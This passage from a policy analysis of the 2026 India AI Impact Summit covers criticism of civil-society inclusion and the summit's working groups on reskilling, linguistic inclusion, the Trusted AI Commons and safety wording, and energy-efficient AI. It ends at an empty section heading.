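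The fullest criticism comes from the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, and the Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies, academics and human rights groups. Both ran large events around the summit. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) credit India with creating more room for civil society through expert groups, accredited events and sessions in the main programme. But they say the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted", and that nobody had defined how contributions would reach the outcomes. They describe a "participation paradox", in which civil society speaks on more and more panels but has hardly any say over the agenda or the decisions. Jhalak Kakkar, one of the four people who wrote the paper, was on the provisional list for the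 public panel in Chennai.

They also object that the organisers kept civil society out on 19 February, when Modi spoke to heads of state and chief executives. This was a poor signal from a summit about inclusion, but it can't have affected the working groups' outputs, which the organisers had presented the day before. Access to the drafts between November and January mattered far more for those outputs.

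The two organisations' joint brief, the Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*, recommends that the host publish a timetable of consultations, keep the written submissions in one public place, explain how they influenced the final decisions, and help people from poorer countries with visas and travel. Only the travel would be especially expensive. These steps would also have made India's figures more persuasive, because readers could have traced a suggestion from one of the 600 citizens or 500 organisations to a line in an output.

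*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, argues that discussion of ethics and safety has moved from the official summits to events around them, such as AI Safety Connect and a symposium on participatory AI research. It also cites an objection from Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. The argument about safety is only partly right for New Delhi, where one of the seven official groups worked on the subject for months. But much of that work took place in private, so people who wanted an open debate had to look elsewhere.

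Nelson also welcomed that this summit, unlike earlier ones, was not by invitation only. Melamed of the UN Foundation enjoyed meeting young Indians who were using AI to start businesses and social projects, according to Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*. This openness is valuable, but it came after the working groups had finished their work.

Brazil co-chaired the safety working group but did not get its main priorities into the summit's final declaration. Its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, went to New Delhi to argue for a larger role for the United Nations in governing AI. Dias (2026), in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, points out that the declaration mentions neither the UN nor multilateralism. Lula reportedly hesitated before endorsing it.

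## Skills and social inclusion

The Human Capital group focused on AI's effects on jobs, and the Inclusion for Social Empowerment group focused on people whom AI systems serve badly or not at all. Both prepared voluntary outputs. On both subjects, governments agreed to less in the New Delhi Declaration than the organisers had first proposed.

### Jobs and training

IndiaAI's *Background Note* argued that AI's disruption of work would be especially hard on developing economies because they lack the means to retrain people. It also said that governments, employers and others barely coordinated and invested too little in AI literacy and technical education. Its goals for the Human Capital group included sharing productivity gains, developing common frameworks or platforms for teaching AI skills, and helping workers move between jobs.

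Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, told the summit on 20 February that about 27% of employment is in the occupations at highest risk of automation once the effects of AI are included, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). Employers may automate some tasks in these occupations and keep the workers, so the figure doesn't mean that 27% of workers will lose their jobs.

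Training may not reach the workers who need it most. Cormann said that only 23% of adults with low literacy skills take part in relevant AI training, compared with 61% of adults with higher literacy skills. A government that offers more of the same courses could therefore widen the gap. Cormann recommended flexible courses in smaller units that suit people's circumstances and work experience.

Even flexible courses need someone to organise them, which is harder where few people have formal jobs. A panellist in Digital Watch's *AI for Social Empowerment* pointed out that formal employment covers less than a tenth of India's workforce. The Press Information Bureau puts the number of informal workers in the country at 490 million, and most of them probably have no employer who would send them on a course.

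Speakers at the group's January meeting in Guwahati wanted lifelong learning to replace scattered training schemes, according to the Press Information Bureau's release (2026). Gautam Barua, a former director of IIT Guwahati, suggested education should aim less at producing individual experts and more at raising many people's abilities with AI tools made for their field. Barua added that workers affected by automation would need social protection. A panel on women's work discussed the automation of entry-level jobs, wider wage gaps and unequal access to AI training. The release, which covers only the first day, presents the meeting mainly as a contribution to Indian policy and names no speaker from the group's partner countries, the Philippines and Rwanda.

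Indian officials disagreed about how serious the threat to jobs was. Syedain Abbasi, a senior official in the state of Assam, warned in Guwahati that AI increasingly works as an autonomous agent. Abbasi thought the concentration of AI in a few global firms could threaten the IT and outsourcing jobs on which India has relied. S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, told the summit not to expect "a massive negative impact" because AI would create many more roles, according to People Matters' *AI Impact Summit*.

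The National e-Governance Division's *Labour Market Resilience in Focus as India AI Impact Summit 2026* reports that participants in a summit session on labour data noted early signs of pressure on younger workers in jobs more exposed to AI. This gives some support to the more worried view. Krishnan may still be right about the total number of jobs, but new roles elsewhere do little to help graduates who can't find their first job.

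### The reskilling principles and the workforce playbook

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration with a list of 92 endorsers. Its passage on human capital lists seven kinds of measures: developing AI specialists, education initiatives, workforce development, training for public officials, public awareness of what AI can do, AI literacy, and better vocational training.

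They then "take note" of the voluntary guiding principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without necessarily approving its contents. The declaration doesn't list the individual principles, so a government could endorse the text without accepting any of them.

Governments that wanted to go further could endorse the principles separately. Twenty-four countries and international organisations did so, as Kulkarni (2026) reports in *From Dialogue to Deployment*, an article in the Indian nationalist weekly *Organiser*. About four times as many endorsed the declaration.

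The playbook is almost certainly the *Equitable AI Transitions Playbook*, which the OECD developed for the summit with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. Kulkarni lists no other workforce playbook among the summit's results. *Mann ki Baat* (2026), a government magazine from the Central Bureau of Communication, presents it as a roadmap for protecting workers' rights as industries adopt AI, and credits the ILO but not the OECD. Cormann described it more modestly, as examples of policies that update skills frameworks and initiatives that train and retrain workers.

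Cormann's description is probably more reliable because the OECD helped write the playbook. If it is right, governments get a set of examples to choose from and have to work out the order themselves. A skills framework, which sets out the abilities that jobs require, also gives workers much less protection than a legal right would.

In *Turning AI ambition into action*, the OECD had earlier promised to help governments identify the skills they need, then address gaps in training and monitor the outcomes over time. It did not say there which outcomes governments should monitor. Course enrolment is the easiest to count, but tracking whether people got or kept work afterwards would be far more informative.

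Speakers at the session on labour data also wanted better measurement of how widely AI is used, according to Lokmat Times (2026). Without it, a government can't easily tell whether people lost their jobs to AI or to an ordinary downturn. The AI companies' pledge to publish usage data might help a little.

*Skills in the AI Age*, a July 2026 OECD report, describes three existing policies that such a playbook could include. In Denmark, employers, unions and the government sit together on councils that shape retraining. Finland offers all its citizens a free online course, *Elements of AI*, now available in several languages. South Korea has a project to teach digital and AI skills to adults of prime working age. Unlike an online course, the Danish model gives workers a say in what the training is for.

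Kulkarni also credits the Human Capital group with A.N.A.V., "a structured framework for workforce management", but doesn't explain the acronym or how the framework works. It does not appear in the declaration. In May 2026, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, on the summit's website, listed the reskilling principles among the outcome documents, but not A.N.A.V. or the workforce playbook. The playbook is also missing from the selection of new papers that the OECD (2026) announced for the summit. These omissions are odd because the playbook is a guide for governments and would be most useful to those with little experience.

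### Who gets the productivity gains

The aim of sharing productivity gains became less prominent as the summit approached. On 8 February, the Press Information Bureau described the group's purpose as equitable training and smooth transitions between jobs, without mentioning shared gains. It also said AI could create millions of jobs by transforming India's technology services. The declaration's passage on human capital mentions neither productivity gains nor workers who lose their jobs. The preamble says AI's promise depends on humanity sharing its benefits, but the declaration doesn't connect this to wages, taxes or social protection.

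The playbook may preserve more of the original aim, given its title and the ILO's involvement. But even excellent training would achieve only part of that aim. Retrained workers can often earn more, but how a company divides the savings from AI among its staff, customers and owners depends much more on competition, bargaining power, and tax and labour law than on training.

At the summit, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that countries needed strong social protection as well as reskilling, according to *AI Era Demands Skills & Social Protection for Job Market Resilience* (2026). On the social empowerment panel, which Digital Watch summarised, one speaker warned that layoffs had already begun and that job counts do not measure the quality of work, for example when algorithms manage gig workers. The speaker called for measures on competition, tax, labour law and social protection.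 Another panellist disclosed a conflict of interest because their foundation owns 70% of Wipro, a large Indian IT company.

The OECD has since gone further than governments did in New Delhi. *Skills in the AI Age* concludes that policy will be decisive in spreading the benefits of AI broadly, and recommends targeted help for workers displaced by technology, according to a summary by Malta's digital authority, the MDIA. The summit's discussion of jobs also continued in *AI and the world of work*, a UN Web TV webinar under the Global Coalition for Social Justice. International organisations are still working on the question, but only governments can change taxes or extend unemployment insurance.

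### What "inclusive by design" means

The inclusion group addressed the narrow range of languages and cultures in AI systems. In the background note, the organisers wrote that indigenous languages are largely absent from AI, that systems contain gender biases, and that some communities risk losing their traditional knowledge. They proposed AI that is "inclusive by design", meaning that developers plan for different users from the start, when they choose data, design the product and decide who will test it. Fixing a finished product is usually harder, particularly if the model has never learned a user's language.

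Language is the clearest barrier to inclusion. A government service that works only in English or Hindi excludes many Indians, however good its AI model is. For people who can't read easily, a service also has to understand and produce speech.

The organisers blamed gender bias in AI systems on a lack of diverse datasets. Christine Arab, the regional director of UN Women, instead said at the summit that when fewer women build AI, fewer products reflect women's lives. She called this a "persistent design gap", according to UN India's *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI*. Better data may stop a recruitment tool from underrating women, but it won't make a company build a product it has never thought of. Arab was speaking at the launch of a casebook of 23 AI applications with measurable benefits for women.

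For people with disabilities, inclusion by design means accessibility. At the summit, India's language platform BHASHINI and Current AI, the public-interest platform launched in Paris, demonstrated a prototype handheld device that recognises objects and answers spoken questions about them in several languages. They opened the prototype to start-ups for further work. The OECD also prepared a report, scheduled for publication on 19 February, that drew on more than 50 interviews to examine how AI could support neurodivergent learners, such as people with autism or dyslexia, in vocational training.

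The organisers wanted AI to respect local cultures and reflect different systems of knowledge. These goals are hard to turn into product requirements, and the organisers gave developers no test for them. They were clearer about participation, saying that people left behind by earlier technologies should shape AI as well as use it.

Speakers at the group's January meeting in Hyderabad wanted to put inclusion, trust and social context at the centre of AI in India, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Hosts Inclusion-Focused AI Working Group at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). They also wanted to build on the country's digital public infrastructure, so the emphasis was again on Indian policy.

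### The platform and the Alliance

The declaration does not use the words "inclusion" or "inclusive". Governments changed the heading of the relevant passage to "Access for Social Empowerment" and did not mention language, gender, disability or culture. The United States reportedly objected to such wording in Paris, so leaving it out may have made the declaration easier for it to endorse.

The change also affected the substance. In the Ministry of External Affairs text, AI helps people by giving them access to knowledge, services, opportunities and "cross-border AI solutions". This treats them mainly as users of systems that others have built. Governments mention greater participation in social and economic life, but not in the development of AI.

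The governments then take note of "a voluntary and collaborative platform" for exchanging knowledge and practices that can spread AI for social empowerment. The declaration does not name the platform or specify who would run it, pay for it or decide which practices to include. It refers to the platform's "development", which suggests that the platform was not yet finished.

India separately announced the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, which 20 countries and UNICEF endorsed. Kulkarni describes it as an "institutional anchor" for a subject that more commercial discussions of AI might neglect. The declaration does not mention the Alliance, but IndiaAI's list of outcomes includes it and omits the platform.

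The Alliance is probably the group of countries that will share practices through the platform, or governments described the Alliance itself as a platform in the declaration. This is an inference from the two lists, based on the platform being the only output there without a name and the Alliance being the obvious match from the same working group. The difference would matter in practice because a platform could be little more than a website, whereas an alliance has members who can set priorities and contribute money or staff.

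Separating the two texts also helped politically, because countries that wanted to commit to inclusion by name could join the Alliance and the others could endorse a declaration that avoided the word. The disadvantage is that only about a fifth as many countries endorsed the Alliance as the declaration.

### BHASHINI as an example

BHASHINI, the Indian government's platform for translation and speech technology, is the best example of what a country could bring to such an exchange. Other services can use it to communicate with people in their own languages. To answer a spoken question, software usually turns the speech into text, translates the text into the language of the service, then translates the answer back and reads it aloud. An error in turning the speech into text can make the answer useless even if the translation is good.

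The platform supports over 36 languages in text and 22 in voice, with more than 350 AI language models, according to the Press Information Bureau. At least 14 languages have text support but no voice support. This gap probably most affects people with little schooling, who are among those who would benefit most from a voice service. The government gave no accuracy figures for individual languages, and a language can count as supported even if the system often gets its speakers' words wrong.

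Kisan e-Mitra, the chatbot for the government's farmer income scheme, shows why voice matters. It works in 11 regional languages and had answered more than 9.5 million questions by February 2026. That is good evidence of demand, but not that the answers were correct or that farmers received money they would otherwise have missed. In its 2026–27 budget, the government also proposed Bharat-VISTAAR, a multilingual advice platform for farmers.

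Other countries could borrow India's methods more easily than its data. Nigeria, one of the inclusion group's partner countries, has hundreds of languages, and recordings of Tamil or Marathi would help very little with Yoruba. Nigerian officials could still learn through an exchange of practices how India recruited speakers, checked recordings and connected the results to public services.

### More than a dataset problem

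In an essay for the collection by Singh and colleagues, Charukeshi Bhatt of Carnegie India argues that inclusion has to begin before anyone assembles a dataset. Bhatt asks who produces a language, who digitises it and who takes part in creating the data. If most of the text comes from officials, adding more of it will give a model plenty of official language but little of the speech people use at home or in a market.

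Bhatt's case is partly about performance. A model trained on little data in a language may answer fluently in it while drawing its reasoning from languages better represented in its training data. Users can easily miss the resulting errors, which could be serious in questions about farming or local law. Bhatt compares this to an image model that redraws an unfamiliar picture differently each time because it fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. The comparison is loose, since chance also affects the images these models generate. The argument about language doesn't depend on it, because users with no other source of information often can't check an answer, whatever caused the error.

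Collecting more text won't solve the problem for every language. Some have several writing systems or none, and some use tone to distinguish meanings, which matters particularly for voice services. Bhatt also cites ethnographic research in Africa in which native speakers found digitised language alien because much of it came from government documents and legislation. In former colonies, the gap between formal and everyday language can be politically sensitive as well as inconvenient.

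Bhatt proposes local language centres where speakers, teachers and specialists would document idioms, oral knowledge and everyday usage. Developers would work directly with farmers, traders and health workers on the vocabulary of their fields. Community members would have long-term paid work labelling and checking data, with safeguards against exposure to disturbing material. These proposals would also help the data workers whom the organisers left out of their background note, but would cost more than collecting text from the internet, and the work would have to continue as languages change.

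Bhatt credits India with dealing with multilingual AI more explicitly than earlier hosts did. That is fair to the summit as a whole, but the declaration doesn't mention languages. The platform only partly meets the objection. It could spread knowledge about how to run a language centre, but governments attached no money to it in the declaration and directed it towards the adoption of AI. Their preference for "scalable practices" also fits poorly with work that depends on knowing one community well. The companies have pledged to test their models in more languages, which may reveal failures, but only after someone has chosen the data.

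BHASHINI comes closer to what Bhatt wants. Its Bhasha Daan programme builds open datasets with help from the public, and Bhatt cites it alongside Masakhane, a project in which researchers and native speakers develop tools for African languages. But "Bhasha Daan" means "language donation", and Bhatt wants developers to treat this work as skilled labour and pay for it.

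## Safe and trusted AI

A chatbot that misreads a farmer's question about pesticides fails as an inclusive service and may hurt someone. Governments need ways to find such faults before people rely on a system. The Safe and Trusted AI working group, which India led with Brazil and Japan, tried to help more countries do this. It prepared a guidance note on AI governance and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools. The group's subject was among the most disputed at the summit because governments left the word "safety" out of the final declaration.

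### Tools before rules

In a background note published by IndiaAI, the organisers gave the group the subtitle "Technology-Led Governance for All". They argued that many countries lack both the rules and the technical means to oversee AI. A regulator can order a bank to stop discriminating against women, but the order has little effect if nobody can test the bank's model for discrimination.

The organisers named several kinds of tools they wanted more countries to have. Testing tools let officials examine a system before deployment. Auditing and bias detection tools can show whether a system treats some groups worse than others. Privacy-enhancing technologies allow analysts to learn from data without seeing individual records. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, such as medical records that should never have been used to train it. The organisers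 warned that without wider access to such tools, the world would have two tiers of AI governance, with effective oversight only in technologically advanced regions.

The organisers preferred this approach to relying solely on regulation that might "stifle innovation". That wording allows for some regulation, but they proposed none. A test can show that a hiring system rejects qualified women, but it can't make the company repair the system, compensate the women or even hand the system over for testing. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics at the IT company Cognizant, told a summit session that "there is no penalty of not being safe" and that companies don't include safety in their financial planning.

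Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, made a similar criticism during the summit week. Its *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* called sharing technical tools "necessary" but insufficient. It compared AI to a newly built house, which buyers trust because of building codes, licensed contractors and standards for materials. Without a building code, an inspector with excellent instruments could measure a wall but not say whether it was acceptable.

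AI has few equivalents of those licences and codes. Partnership on AI found that people who assess AI systems have no clear career path or accreditation, that there is too little demand for independent assessments, and that developers have little incentive to let outsiders examine their models. Developing countries face further obstacles, including a shortage of specialists and computing infrastructure, gaps in regulation and fear of diplomatic backlash. Free tools would make assessments cheaper but would do little about most of the other problems.

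### From Chennai to the Trusted AI Commons

The group discussed a shared collection at its Chennai conclave in December 2025. The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras hosted it with the IndiaAI Mission, according to NeGD's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave*. Balaraman Ravindran, the group's Indian co-chair, heads the centre.

*India's AI Safety Push* reported MeitY's announcement that participants would look for ways to set up an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South". It would contain shared datasets, governance resources, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. The programme, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, also mentions tools and best practices. But it lists the "need and interest" in such a repository as a discussion topic, so the organisers apparently still wanted to find out whether other countries would use one.

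They also sought advice from outside governments. Peter Mattson, president of MLCommons, which develops shared AI benchmarks, was due to give a keynote by video. The provisional panel included people from the UK AI Security Institute, Microsoft Research, the Indian IT company Infosys and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models.

Safety was still prominent in the Chennai discussions. Speakers drew attention to the growing number of AI safety incidents worldwide, according to IIT Madras, and in its announcement the ministry mentioned a need for governance frameworks that are "scalable, enforceable" and suited to different countries. The final outputs are voluntary, so they are not enforceable.

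By 10 February 2026 the collection had become the Trusted AI Commons. *India AI Summit*, a commentary by Varsha Radhakrishnan of the Centre for Public Policy Research in Kochi, describes the Commons' framework, which starts from the observation that governments broadly agree on the principles of responsible AI but have few means of putting them into practice. The Commons is meant to supply evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments and methods for reducing bias. It also covers red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

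The framework describes the Commons as an open, "federated" repository, which usually means that contributors keep their own tools and the shared collection directs users to them. Any country may use it, but it is mainly intended for countries with few resources. A government can take one benchmark, adapt it and apply it under its own laws without adopting anything else.

India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and networks of volunteers contribute the material. The framework imposes no obligations and creates no liability. By February, UNICEF and 22 countries had endorsed it, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the UK, but not the United States.

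Radhakrishnan gives the example of a country like Nigeria or Tanzania that wants to check whether an AI system for government procurement is fair. A shared benchmark would help officials who otherwise have none. But a fairness test written for American lenders would probably miss the ethnic and linguistic divisions that matter in Lagos. Tests also go out of date quickly as models improve, and it's doubtful that volunteers and a steering group that meets every six months could maintain a large collection.

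On 17 February, during the summit, the OECD and its partners invited practitioners, researchers and developers worldwide to submit open-source tools for testing and monitoring AI, with a deadline of 31 March. The partners were the summit organisers, the UK AI Security Institute, the French AI company Mistral, the Firefox developer Mozilla, and ROOST, a non-profit that builds online safety tools. The OECD would add selected tools to its existing catalogue, and the submissions would also help shape the "upcoming" Commons, which was therefore not yet running when governments recognised it in the declaration.

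There is little public sign that the Commons was in use by December 2026. IndiaAI's list of summit outcomes includes the framework, which is only a plan for a repository. The OECD's older *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is active, and on 27 August 2026 it gained an open-source toolkit that connects red-teaming, human review and other checks to decisions about releasing a system. A government that needs a testing tool today can look there. To justify a second collection, the Commons would have to offer something extra, such as tests in neglected languages or help with using tests.

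### The guidance note on AI governance

The declaration mentions the group's other output in half a sentence, as the "voluntary guidance note" of the Commons. IndiaAI lists it as a separate document, the *Guidance Note on AI Governance*.

The note probably came from the second main topic in Chennai, how countries in the Global South could put AI governance principles into practice. According to CeRAI's programme, the organisers wanted practical models and realistic roadmaps suited to different regions. They held a closed round table on the topic as well as the public panel, and Yoichi Iida, the group's Japanese co-chair, was due to speak just before the panel.

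If the note follows that plan, it should complement the Commons. Officials can use a benchmark to find out whether a medical chatbot gives wrong answers in Swahili, and guidance could help them decide who should run the test, how many errors are too many and who can stop a hospital from using the chatbot. The organisers' emphasis on tools left these questions open. Governments could consult the note for answers, but it is voluntary, so patients could not rely on it in court.

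The note has received much less attention than the Commons. Ravindran discussed its purpose on a Carnegie India podcast, but *Notes from Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) lists the Commons among the summit's voluntary initiatives and omits the note. Radhakrishnan doesn't discuss the note either.

The Safe and Trusted AI working group is easy to confuse with the India AI Governance Guidelines, a domestic framework that the Indian government linked to the summit. According to the Press Information Bureau, the guidelines have seven principles, which the government also calls sutras, and provide for an AI Governance Group, an AI Safety Institute, and a committee of experts on technology and policy.

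The institute matters for the Commons because its secretariat's host needs people who can judge whether a test is any good. Sengupta (2026) reports in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* that India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025 to promote research based on Indian languages, datasets and social conditions. Twenty months later, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) was still calling for one, warning that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world. The headline suggests that at least some Indian observers didn't regard the announced institute as a working one.

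### The Global South network

On 20 February, the last official day of the summit, five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI: Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. The network brings together research institutes and civil society groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Governments supported it but don't run it. The launch event's title used the phrase "AI Safety Research Network", so here too "trustworthy" replaced "safety" in the network's name.

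Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, told the audience that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, according to the transcript from Digital Watch. Local organisations could partly fill the gap because they see how people actually use AI systems and can notice risks that laboratory tests miss. Aneja announced five projects for the following year:

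- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- work on public procurement, so that governments can use test results when they buy AI
- better evaluation methods, including ways to study effects on labour markets
- an assessment of whether AI tools for health information meet the needs of clinicians

The work on procurement may prove the most useful. Governments are large customers, and when they refuse to buy a system that fails a test, they create the penalty that Banifatemi found missing. They can do this without a new law. The method works less well for AI products that people use directly, such as a general chatbot on a phone.

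Two speakers gave examples of harms that an English-language test would miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that a phrase meaning a pregnant woman's waters have broken can translate literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot relying on that translation could miss an emergency. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub suggested that a farming tool with a male voice might increase violence against women where gender inequality is high. The second risk is more speculative, but both speakers showed that testers need to understand people's lives as well as their language.

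Such knowledge is hard to collect on a large scale. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Chair's organisation works on 50. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, asked how careful work with communities could extend to thousands of languages and continue after the first round of tests. Ravindran raised the problem of several similar networks starting at once in Africa, in China and through the United Nations. He asked them to coordinate and concentrate on problems that need cooperation across borders.

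Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the new network "timely but also late". He said Kenya was the only member from the Global South in the international group of AI safety institutes, which governments launched in 2024 to coordinate their testing. Sengupta lists ten members, including Kenya and Singapore, so the claim is right unless Singapore counts as part of the Global South. India is not on the list, though it was asking other countries to share safety tools through a secretariat in India.

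### From "safe" to "secure"

The Indian government still used the name "Safe and Trusted AI" in its public explainer of 8 February. Two days later, the EU Council's secretariat sent national delegates a revised draft of the declaration, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Council of the EU, 2026), with the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". The passage under that heading is the same as in the final text, so negotiators had settled the change more than a week before the leaders met. It is unclear who asked for it.

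Safety and security overlap, but security usually means protection against people who attack, steal or misuse a system, while safety also covers harm that happens without an attacker. At its summit session on testing tools, the OECD gave the example of an AI system that offers biased medical advice or invents legal precedents. Such a system may not have been hacked, but it is still unsafe to use. Security is likewise only one part of Sengupta's definition of AI safety, which covers work to make systems reliable and secure and to prevent harm to individuals, communities and democratic institutions.

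The declaration makes up for some of what was lost by calling for AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust". A robust system should at least work reliably in unfamiliar conditions. Governments also recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and policy frameworks "that enable innovation". The last phrase is close to the organisers' original concern about regulation.

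New Delhi was following a wider trend. Britain had renamed its own institute a year earlier, and Sengupta reports that the international group of safety institutes became the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. These changes did not always mean less attention to severe dangers. Singh and colleagues note that such institutes now test models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological threats. British officials who talk about AI security may therefore mean some of the dangers that dominated discussion at Bletchley. The New Delhi text does not define security or name any threat, so endorsers can read the word much more narrowly.

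Singh and colleagues also counted references to "AI safety" in the main text of each summit. They found 15 in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi Declaration. The count is crude because the texts differ in length, and some references are probably to institutions with "safety" in their names rather than to any danger.

The words "safe", "safety", "risk", "harm" and "frontier" do not appear in the Indian Ministry of External Affairs text. "Trust" and words formed from it appear five times. Governments acknowledge AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources and refer vaguely to "potential security aspects". They describe no other way the technology could do damage, so they give little explanation of why trust in it needs to be built.

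### The dispute over frontier risks

Some critics concluded that the summit had stopped addressing the dangers of frontier AI, such as models that help people build weapons or that escape human control. CPPR's Radhakrishnan describes India's agenda as a deliberate move away from a focus on risk, and places India closer to the United States than to the EU in its emphasis on opportunity. Radhakrishnan also cites Amnesty International's complaint that AI summits have produced "soft governance instruments" instead of meaningful action. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

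The declaration and the promises that AI companies made in New Delhi support this criticism. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these promises cover only usage data and tests in more languages. Both are useful, but neither would let a government determine whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Ravindran disputes the conclusion. Carnegie India presented the interview with him as a correction to the "narrative" that India had moved away from safety and frontier risks. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that the proposal for a commons, which they still call the AI Safety Commons, showed India's continued commitment to safety even though India did not push for the word "safety" in the declaration.

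Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, argued at the launch of the Global South network that countries need tools and benchmarks to deal with the risks of frontier models. The scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio had identified those risks, but Singh said that "just identifying the risk is not sufficient". His example was about language. India has 22 official languages, and developers evaluate most models mainly in English. This is a good argument for multilingual testing, but it addresses a different problem from the dangers in Bengio's report.

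Other participants also noticed a good deal of safety work in New Delhi. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* lists AI safety and testing among the subjects of several discussions. Casovan, who heads a centre at the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, had expected less emphasis on cooperation and shared tools. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Casovan wrote that this emphasis almost seemed like a return to the first summit in Britain.

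The disagreement is partly about what "safety" means. Thigo wanted it to include bias, misinformation and damage to the environment, while Banifatemi complained that it had no clear definition. The working group clearly did safety work if the term covers a chatbot that misunderstands a woman in labour, a problem that earlier hosts had largely neglected. It did much less to prevent catastrophes from the most advanced models.

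The Commons could still help a little with the second kind of safety, because red-teaming methods are useful for many sorts of tests and the UK AI Security Institute took part in the call for tools. But an open collection run by volunteers is poorly suited to testing whether a model has dangerous abilities. That work requires scientific specialists and, ideally, access to the model before its release. Some of the tests would also be unwise to publish because they might teach an attacker what to try.

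Singh and colleagues write that evaluations can be expensive and that large companies and state-backed institutes often carry them out alone. For the next summit, they suggest that Switzerland start a discussion about an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models independently. Such an institution would address the critics' concerns much better than a repository, but it would need money and the companies' cooperation.

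India's defenders also argue that the softer wording led more countries to support the text. The United States and Britain, which had not joined the Paris statement, endorsed the New Delhi one, as did China and Russia. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign that India balanced very different approaches to AI.

The sequence fits the argument, but it doesn't show that the word "safety" was the obstacle. The United States, Britain and China had all agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which used the term far more often. Neither the British objections in Paris nor the reported American ones were about that word, and the New Delhi text also leaves out the inclusive language that the American government disliked. "Secure" may have pleased the British government, but it could have been included without deleting "safe". The American government had also changed since Bletchley. The texts and circumstances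 differ in so many ways that nobody can tell from the endorsements alone which omission mattered.

It is still plausible that a stronger text would have lost the support of the United States. Singh and colleagues report that the US delegation used the summit to reject any global governance of AI. But the softer language did less for the group's main output, the Trusted AI Commons. The United States endorsed a declaration that recognises the Commons but did not endorse the Commons itself, even though its name no longer included "safety".

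India does not seem to have objected to the word. In July 2026 its junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva that the country was committed to a future in which AI is "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). The omission in New Delhi is therefore more likely to have been a concession to other governments. In Geneva, Singh was speaking only for India and didn't need 90 other endorsers to agree.

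## Energy-efficient AI and AI for science

To test or run an AI model, governments need reliable electricity for the computers or access to computers elsewhere. The Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency group worked on AI's demand for energy, water and land. The Science group tried to help researchers in more countries use AI. Both groups produced voluntary outputs. Their subjects came under the planet theme, which originally covered resource use, the climate and scientific discovery.

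### Why energy is also a question of access

IndiaAI's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Background Note* proposes making every stage of AI more efficient, including training a model, adapting it to a particular task and running it for users, because the organisers were concerned about countries with weak infrastructure.

According to the Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group's *Playbook for Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure* (2026), a large AI data centre typically needs 100 megawatts and uses as much electricity as about 100,000 households. The playbook also reports that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated 42.4 gigawatt-hours over about 15 weeks. That is an average of roughly 17 megawatts.

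AI data centres also need electricity 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. In countries with daily power cuts, the grid can't meet that requirement, so operators often generate their own electricity, usually from diesel.

A weak grid mainly prevents a country from running large models itself. People there can still use models on computers abroad over the internet, but their government then depends on a good connection and a foreign supplier, which may be unacceptable for medical or tax records. At a summit session on 20 February, the French minister Anne Le Hénanff warned that massive models create new divides by excluding regions with few resources, according to Digital Watch's *Smaller Footprint Bigger Impact Building Sustainable AI for the Future* (2026).

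Smaller models can avoid part of the problem. In a comparison cited by the working group, a small language model used about a fifteenth as much energy as a large one to summarise text, and about a thirty-seventh as much to translate it. Darli AI, a farming advice service from Ghana, works in 27 languages and answers farmers by WhatsApp, text message or phone call. The Kenyan power company KenGen has set up a 52-kilowatt modular data centre, about 2,000 times smaller than a typical large one. These systems suit specific jobs, but a country that relies on them alone will lack the computing power for much advanced research.

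### Ten guiding principles

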